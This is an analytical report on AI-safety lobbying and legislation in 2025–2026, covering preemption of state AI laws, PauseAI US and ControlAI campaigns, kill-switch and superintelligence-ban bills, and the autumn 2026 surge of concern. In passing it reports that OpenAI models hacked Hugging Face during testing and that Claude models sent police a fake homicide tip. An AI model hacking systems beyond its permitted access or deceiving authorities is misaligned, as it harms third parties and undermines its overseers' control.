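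The sponsors divided the package into separate bills and narrowed the preemption. They introduced the safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that states could not impose new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for people and companies that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. The clause targeted three state laws on the most powerful models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

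In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that included what she called floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

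Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text by the end of November. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats.

Preemption therefore shrank twice in six months, from a freeze on all state rules about building AI to a ban on three kinds of rule, and then to a minimum standard that states may exceed. The evidence that constituents' calls caused either change is weak. The first change came about five weeks after the letters from state lawmakers and advocacy groups, and the sponsors had published the draft to collect objections. The second came 16 days after an election that gave Trahan's party control of the House and left her with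 much less need for a Republican partner. Groups asked supporters to contact Congress about the draft, but nobody has published a count of those contacts or a statement from either sponsor's office that the contacts mattered.

### A defeat for technology companies, or a win for AI safety

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, argued that the July 2025 vote was a victory for groups that distrust technology companies and only incidentally one for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. His best evidence is that Blackburn was ready to accept a compromise, a five-year moratorium that spared laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, and backed out only when it seemed not to spare them. She did not ask for an exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. Hashim thought that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047, the California bill on extreme AI risks that the governor vetoed in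 2024, would probably have passed.

If he is right, a group campaigning about human extinction can learn little from July 2025 about how effective its own calls would be. Bannon's viewers phoned about Big Tech, children and conservatives. Nobody ran a campaign that produced as many calls about loss of control over advanced AI from people with no ties to the Republican Party.

One reply is that a vote has the same effect whatever the motives behind it. California enacted SB 53 about three months after the Senate vote, and the New York and Illinois laws followed. All three laws deal with catastrophic risk, and each would have endangered its state's broadband money under Cruz's text. AI safety groups benefited from other people's anger, but they also made their own case. A think tank in their network published the most specific argument against the compromise within hours of the new text. It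 is ordinary political skill to choose a fight where powerful allies want the same outcome, and a small movement has few other ways to win.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to testing Hashim's bet. The July 2026 version would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk and left child-protection laws in place, which is almost the moratorium he imagined. Support was hard to win, but the bill attracted sponsors from both parties, and even some defenders of state regulation accept the way it divides responsibilities. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI safety bill the White House opposed, told a panel on 1 December that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington deals with catastrophic risks. This suggests that Hashim was right about which state laws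 have the fewest defenders. The test is imperfect, because the bill also offered federal safety rules that the 2025 moratorium lacked.

A coalition that can stop a bill may not be able to pass one. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said after the 2025 vote that it was easy for everyone to agree on what they did not want, but harder to say what they did want. The June 2026 draft, for example, contained binding safety duties and outside audits for the most powerful models, but many of the groups that had fought the moratorium wanted Congress to reject it because of what it would do to the states. Trahan's floor would meet their main objection, but companies would still face stricter rules in some states than in others, which is why they wanted a federal law in the first place.

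## Meetings and messages organised by PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI US and ControlAI argue directly to legislators that AI could cause human extinction. They ask for far more than the coalition against preemption, which asked Congress to leave state laws alone and drew most of its callers for reasons other than extinction. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause work on the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defines superintelligence as autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. PauseAI US works mainly through volunteers who call and visit their own representatives, while ControlAI works mainly through paid staff who brief legislators, with constituents' messages as support.

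### PauseAI US's volunteers

PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. The local groups run events, collect petition signatures and arrange meetings between constituents and their representatives.

PauseAI Phoenix held its *Grassroots action workshop* in a library study room in Tempe, Arizona. Volunteers enter their details on a website, which finds their representative and two senators and fills in an email to them. A phone tool then calls the volunteer and connects them to the three Washington offices in turn, with a suggested script. Volunteers who call in the evening always get voicemail, which presumably suits nervous callers. The organisers call lobbying "a numbers game", in which the number of contacts matters more than exactly what people say, and recommend making contact every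 month or every week.

That advice fits poorly with the Michigan experiment and the 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, neither of which found much gain from contacts beyond the first 20 or so. It also makes the total of 5,000 hard to interpret. Someone who uses both tools once makes six contacts, or 72 a year if they do so every month. About 70 people doing this monthly for a year could have produced all 5,000, though the real number is surely higher.

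The total may also be too low. PauseAI US was tracking calls through a Google form that callers had to fill in, and it was raising $10,000 for software that would log them automatically. It credits 500 of the reported calls with helping to prevent preemption, which is fewer than one per member of Congress.

In April 2026 PauseAI US brought volunteers to Washington for its first national lobbying conference. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* lists a full day of training on Sunday 12 April. On Monday volunteers were to meet with the offices of their own representative and senators and then join a demonstration outside the Capitol. Tuesday was set aside for any remaining meetings. The organisers arranged meetings for at least 60 people, some from as far away as Idaho and Alaska.

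The volunteers asked members to support a treaty and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. More modestly, they asked members to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025. It would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The volunteers also asked members on relevant committees for hearings.

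Most of the meetings were with staff. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas planned to attend one, but because of a vote she could only stop by to say hello. Staff asked sensible questions, including how soon the volunteers expected dangerous AI, but their job includes being polite to visitors. PauseAI US's fundraising page gives no count of members who spoke out, cosponsored a bill or requested a hearing after a meeting. Congressional staff rank visits as the most influential contact for an undecided member, but a member who has never thought about an AI treaty may need several visits just to become undecided.

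*You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, by a volunteer in Pittsburgh, describes setting up a small coalition of local groups, including a musicians' union, and meeting a House member's aide. The aide already worried about extinction and had urged his boss to take it more seriously, but his boss kept replying that he needed to see that it was a top priority for his constituents. The member may have said this only to put off the aide, but if he meant it, a few dozen constituents might persuade him when another expert briefing would not.

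The coalition had its first meeting before the Hugging Face incident in July, so the volunteer already had a contact to send news coverage to when it happened. That led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who covers AI. The office has not made a public statement, and no law has followed.

### ControlAI's briefings and its message count

ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain the risk and then ask them to sign a statement. They encourage those who sign to speak publicly and later to propose legislation. Constituents take part through online tools, including a form email and *Mail your Congress Members*, which generates a paper letter that ControlAI mails for them.

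ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that more than 110 UK lawmakers had joined its coalition. It also reported that over 30,000 people in the two countries had used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages. ControlAI's page on its US work now gives the number of messages as more than 195,000.

Very few of the 279 lawmakers sit in Congress. By May, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, according to an assessment by the Effective Altruism Forum user lgonza and a co-author. The two disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff helped found, that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft, and that much of their data came from ControlAI.

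The 160,000 messages average about five per person, as one would expect if many Americans wrote to all three of their members more than once. UK subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails, so roughly 150,000 messages went to US lawmakers. If all of these went to Congress, each member received an average of about 280 over more than a year, which is fewer than a typical House office receives from all sources in one working day.

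Under Dickens's model, 150,000 messages would have about an 8% chance of changing the outcome of a vote, but no vote has taken place. The superintelligence bills of September 2026 went to House and Senate committees, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The table separates what the two organisations did from what legislators did.

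| | PauseAI US | ControlAI in the US | ControlAI in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 194 meetings, 5,000+ calls and emails | 18 members and staff of 90+ offices briefed, about 150,000 messages | 160+ meetings, 10,000+ emails |
| Statements and proposals by legislators | None reported | A superintelligence bill that it advised on | 125 signatures, two Lords debates, an amendment and a bill |
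| Changes in law | None | None | None |

The claim that ControlAI advised on the US bill comes from the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!*, which also reports that neither that bill nor the UK one is likely to pass. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings there, and ControlAI's own leaders testified at them. The report also says ControlAI "sparked" the two debates in the House of Lords. The summary of Lgonza's assessment says ControlAI "spearheaded" those debates, but the main text says only that they followed the campaign.

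### Who won the UK signatures

lgonza estimates that constituents' emails directly produced only about 5 to 10 of the 125 UK signatures (4% to 8%). Briefings produced many more. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing, so 160 briefings would yield about 78 signatures. Neither emails nor briefings explain the remaining 40 or so.

Some of the 40 probably came from other politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament, writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win and the next 30 or 40 came steadily through briefings. After that, supporters introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

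García Martínez thinks emails helped at this stage by making MPs more aware of the issue, so they may have contributed to more than the 5 to 10 signatures lgonza counts. But most of the emails arrived in the second half of 2025, when the campaign was already spreading between colleagues. By then, she acknowledges, deepfakes and rapid progress in AI were making politicians take notice anyway.

About 46 of the signers are members of the House of Lords, who have no constituents, so constituent contact can't explain their signatures. Another 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which leaves about 47 members of the House of Commons, or 7% of its 650 seats.

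Emails look less wasteful when measured by the time they take. Each signature that lgonza credits to emails took between 1,000 and 2,000 of them. At two minutes each, Dickens's estimate for a form letter, that is 33 to 67 hours of supporters' time. ControlAI's three or so UK advisers each won about 31 signatures a year, or one per 55 hours or so of paid work. The two methods may therefore take similar amounts of time per signature, although the emails might have won fewer signatures if nobody had been briefing the same MPs.

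Lgonza's assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited politicians unusually quickly for its size. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, gives reason to doubt that this speed matters. Launched in 2005, it got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in support of a climate law. It gained 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, or roughly 6 to 12 a year for each member of its parliamentary staff, well below ControlAI's 31. But Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The letters don't fully explain that success, because the Big Ask also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and an issue the public already knew.

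### What a signature costs

A politician can sign ControlAI's UK statement with little risk. It begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits while superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it without contradicting the Labour government's promise.

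Lgonza nonetheless rates the statement as a demanding request, because signers publicly call for specific and somewhat controversial regulation on a technically complex issue. García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal", and outsiders can indeed check a named signature, whereas they have to trust ControlAI about how many meetings it held and messages people sent.

The signers' later actions are more informative. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's supporters, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with about ten colleagues from three parties. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill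 switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that another supporter, Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a shutdown power in the Lords.

More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban, a much stronger request than the original statement. This suggests that support for action was more than a polite gesture, although they may not all have signed that statement, and the summer's AI incidents had changed the politics. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It has also rejected a kill switch. Bills like Sobel's, which individual MPs introduce without government backing, rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

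Nobody knows how many of these politicians would have acted without ControlAI. Its list of supporters includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who presumably knew about the subject already. PauseAI UK was also lobbying Parliament. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by more than 60 politicians, and that December it helped organise a Commons debate on AI safety. Lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because the UK was the only country where so many legislators had made such statements. But the UK also has DeepMind's headquarters and a government AI Security Institute, and it hosted the first global AI safety summit, all of which could have contributed.

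### Whether it would work in Congress

The British results show that politicians who have never heard the case for extinction risk will sometimes accept it after one conversation. But ControlAI says it approached all of the UK's roughly 1,400 lawmakers, and it has briefed only a little over 150, so the conversion rate of one in two applies to roughly the most willing tenth of lawmakers.

Politicians themselves are also harder to meet in Washington. In the UK, 126 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings were with parliamentarians in person. In the US, ControlAI has briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices. A convinced aide still has to persuade a legislative director, a chief of staff and the member, and much of the argument may get lost along the way.

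Members of Congress also have more to lose than UK peers, who never face an election. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 midterms, largely against politicians they saw as obstacles to AI development. A member of Congress worried about such spending needs visible support from voters more, so constituents may matter more in the US than the UK figures suggest.

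On the other hand, a single member can do more in Congress than in the Commons. British governments usually control the Commons timetable and can block a backbencher's bill by refusing to support it. Members of Congress have more freedom to defy their leaders, and a committee chair or a few wavering senators can decide what happens to a provision, as they did with the 2025 moratorium. If support in Congress spread as it did in the UK, where it began to grow quickly at around 3% of lawmakers, ControlAI would need about 17 members to reach that point. It has not published a comparable count of US supporters.

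### The risk of sounding extreme

Staff and MPs who saw a draft of the UK statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it. García Martínez says she sometimes believed them, but kept the word because leading experts were using it. The statement got more than 100 signatures, though the word may still have put some politicians off, since those who found it absurd could decline the meeting.

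Some congressional staff react badly. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, says an aide once asked him whether his side were the idiots who wanted China to win. He says he replied that it would be foolish for the US to pause alone and that it should negotiate an agreement, as it had in the Cold War, which at least got the aide to think. A volunteer with one day of training might not have had that answer ready, which may be why PauseAI US covers China in its talking points.

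PauseAI US also has a strategic reason for asking for a treaty that most members will refuse to support. It expects most of its impact to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable, so that milder safety laws become easier to pass. A member who rejected the treaty but supported the AI Risk Evaluation Act would then count as a success. But almost any new AI safety law would fit this theory, whether or not the volunteers contributed to it. Asking for a treaty could also make milder laws harder to pass, if an office that dismisses the treaty becomes less willing to listen to anyone else who mentions extinction.

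*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* is a post about PauseAI, the international federation that is separate from PauseAI US. One commenter worries that if such a movement succeeds, others could take over the political will it has built. The commenter cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to protect the public from the railroads but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. PauseAI tries to prevent this by binding its chapters to a charter and keeping the right to withdraw its name from them. ControlAI refuses to support policies that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. These rules keep the organisations on message, but a legislator who gets a few hundred messages about extinction can still respond by backing the data-centre moratorium.

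## The surge of public concern in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. It brought a mass audience to an argument that PauseAI US and ControlAI had been making to legislators one office at a time.

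Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week. Eleven weeks later, the two bills 5 Calls was asking people to support were still in committee.

| Date in 2026 | Outside Congress | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 21–23 July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
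| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns, and Anthropic colleagues back him | Members of both parties call for action |
| 11–13 September | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI call for slower development | Democrats ask the House to stay in session, and the Speaker rejects an emergency session |
| 16 September | | The House leaves, and one senator blocks a kill switch bill |
| 23–24 September | | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban |
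| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers | |
| 26 November | | The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee |

### Bills that came before the surge

Coxon's resignation cannot explain why either bill exists. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by 6 August Lieu was telling CNBC that Congress had to pass it that year because of the hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the superintelligence ban five days before Coxon resigned. Publicity about the resignation may have sped up the ban or won it more sponsors, but Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already committed to it.

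Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) goes much further than a kill switch. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans at most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard, it would also halt the training of any system that uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

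The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* found that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from company insiders and included members who rarely comment on AI. On 9 September, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with China. That week Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face hack. Others used the moment to promote bills they had already written, including Lieu, who called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his.

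### The House goes home

When Coxon resigned, the House had four days left in session before the midterm elections. On 11 September, a group of Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California sent a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The letter's text appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a repost of a CNBC report. Ten House members from both parties also asked leaders that month to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

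Johnson told CNN on 13 September that rushing into an emergency session would mean losing the race with China. President Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 15 September Johnson said that Congress couldn't yet write rules because it lacked the latest information from the AI companies, and that the companies should "self-police" in the meantime, according to Shutt in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*. The House left the next day for a seven-week break.

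AI was probably not the main reason leaders sent members home when they did. As McDaniel (2026) explained in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, Republicans were in danger of losing the House and wanted to campaign, and leaders also seemed eager to avoid a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sending members home a day early kept Republican Thomas Massie from forcing that vote on the Thursday.

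Johnson did plan a vote that week on one AI-related bill, about data centres. It was apparently the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would ask state regulators to consider making data centres pay their own grid costs. Electricity bills are easier for members to discuss with voters than human extinction, and the legislation contained no requirements for companies that build AI models.

The Senate stayed a little longer, and on 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked it to advance his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, arguing that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected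 as another delay. There was no roll call to show how many senators supported the bill. Paul had helped to strip the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but a senator can consistently oppose federal limits on both states and companies.

### What callers asked for

5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* tells callers to choose up to three of six requests. They can ask their representative or senators to support the superintelligence ban, support the AI Kill Switch Act, set up a bipartisan committee on AI, or hold hearings on AI systems that escaped their safeguards. The other two requests concern data centres and the Trump administration's AI dealings with China.

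This lets people talk about what worries them most, but it is a poor way to win cosponsors. Callers can combine one, two or three requests in 41 ways, so ten callers to the same office could easily give ten different messages and no clear demand. The same script is also used for calls to senators, who can't cosponsor H.R. 9917 because it is a House bill.

The two bills are also in tension, because a caller who asks for both is asking for a pause that the kill switch bill's own sponsors don't want. Lieu said in October that slowing AI development was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. His cosponsor, Moran, had written in response to Coxon that "we need AI to flourish".

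The kill switch bill might not cover the Hugging Face hack, which 5 Calls gives as a reason to support it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The hack began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. No call script mentions this gap, and fixing it in the bill's text is a job for inside lobbying. ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and two other groups endorsed the bill in July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, so they are well placed to do it.

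No congressional office or call platform appears to have published a count of calls or mail about AI that autumn. Reporters got such figures from individual offices during the SOPA and TikTok campaigns, and from the Senate when calls overwhelmed its phones in February 2025. The lack of similar reports in September 2026 is weak evidence that AI calls did not overwhelm offices, though a steady rise could have gone unreported. AI callers were also competing for attention with callers on other issues, as 5 Calls had 52 active issues, including the impeachment of Hegseth.

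### What moved members to speak

Most of the first statements came too early for a contact campaign to have caused them. Coxon posted on a Tuesday, and a flurry of proposals followed that Wednesday. The 5 Calls alert on federal regulation, at least in its current wording, links to a news report from 15 September and names a bill introduced on 23 September, a week after the House left. Some people surely phoned their representatives on their own as soon as they read Coxon's thread, but members had little time to learn of those calls before commenting.

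Members cited the insiders. Ted Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal) that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before. Coxon was also more credible than most messengers because he gave up his equity in Anthropic to speak, which is a far stronger sign of conviction than a thirty-second call or a letter that a chatbot might have written.

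Several times in 2026, new information from inside the AI industry was the most obvious trigger for a push to regulate AI. A bill followed within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on unintended behaviour by its Claude models, which included sending police a fake homicide tip. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* credited the report with giving the AI Kill Switch Act fresh momentum. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) described how leading Democrats demanded new restrictions in late November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies.

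Statements from company leaders had a more mixed effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Their statements helped Democrats, who could say that even the industry wanted rules, but also let Johnson reply that companies wanting to slow down didn't need the government's permission.

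Constituents could still have influenced members without contacting them. A member who sees a post with 76 million views can guess that voters will ask about it, and may speak first to avoid looking complacent. The member would be responding partly to voters, but not to a contact campaign. A jump in cosponsors after 8 September wouldn't show that calls had worked either, since every member was reading the same news.

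*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports a senior House Democrat's view that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to resign was his own. The accusation resembles the charge of astroturfing that advocacy groups face when their supporters write to Congress.

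### Getting a bill introduced and getting a vote

Any member can introduce a bill without committing anyone else to act on it, and in September 2026 doing so was an easy way to get into the news. A vote normally needs the cooperation of a committee chair and the majority's leaders, who had little reason to divide their party over AI seven weeks before an election. Saxena reports that eleven AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July, before the surge, and that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

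Callers have little leverage at this stage. Johnson represents one district in Louisiana, so almost nobody who wanted a vote was his constituent. People elsewhere could press him only through their own representatives, and the six requests in the 5 Calls script don't include that. Callers could also have asked representatives to sign a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor if 218 members sign. Signatures are harder to get than cosponsorships, because a majority member who signs is openly defying the leadership.

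Congress has responded quickly to some emergencies. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) mentions the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when Republican administrations worked with Democrats in Congress. The president wanted action in both cases, but in September 2026 Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and told the United Nations that his administration would encourage superintelligence.

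Agreement between leaders also explains why limits on AI chip exports had better prospects in late November than the AI Kill Switch Act. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding the limits to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The AI Kill Switch Act had bipartisan sponsors and public attention, but no similar agreement between the leaders.

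### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is the best sign that AI had become salient, but the question combined two very different concerns. McDaniel found that candidates who were asked what else mattered immediately brought up data centres, which people associate with job losses and other worries as well as safety. The poll also doesn't show how many votes shifted between parties because of AI. Republicans were already at risk of losing the House before Coxon resigned.

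The election may do more for AI bills than any calls to Congress that autumn. New Hampshire's smoking ban similarly passed after voters replaced three senators. In September, many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. Lieu will become caucus chair in January, the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the superintelligence ban, wants the ban at the top of the agenda on the first day.

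Congress had produced little by the end of November. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs, but a caucus can't send a bill to the floor. Lieu still wanted a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ends on 3 January. He had some Republican support, including from Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who had endorsed the idea of a kill switch in October. Guthrie chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but the bill was in the Homeland Security Committee. If the Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban don't pass in time, their sponsors will have to recruit cosponsors again in the new Congress.

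Democrats also disagree about how to handle AI. Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Even a united party would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. That makes the superintelligence ban very unlikely to pass. A kill switch has a better chance, since Trump has said he favours one and Kennedy has written a Republican version. However, Kennedy would leave control of the switch to the companies, while Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
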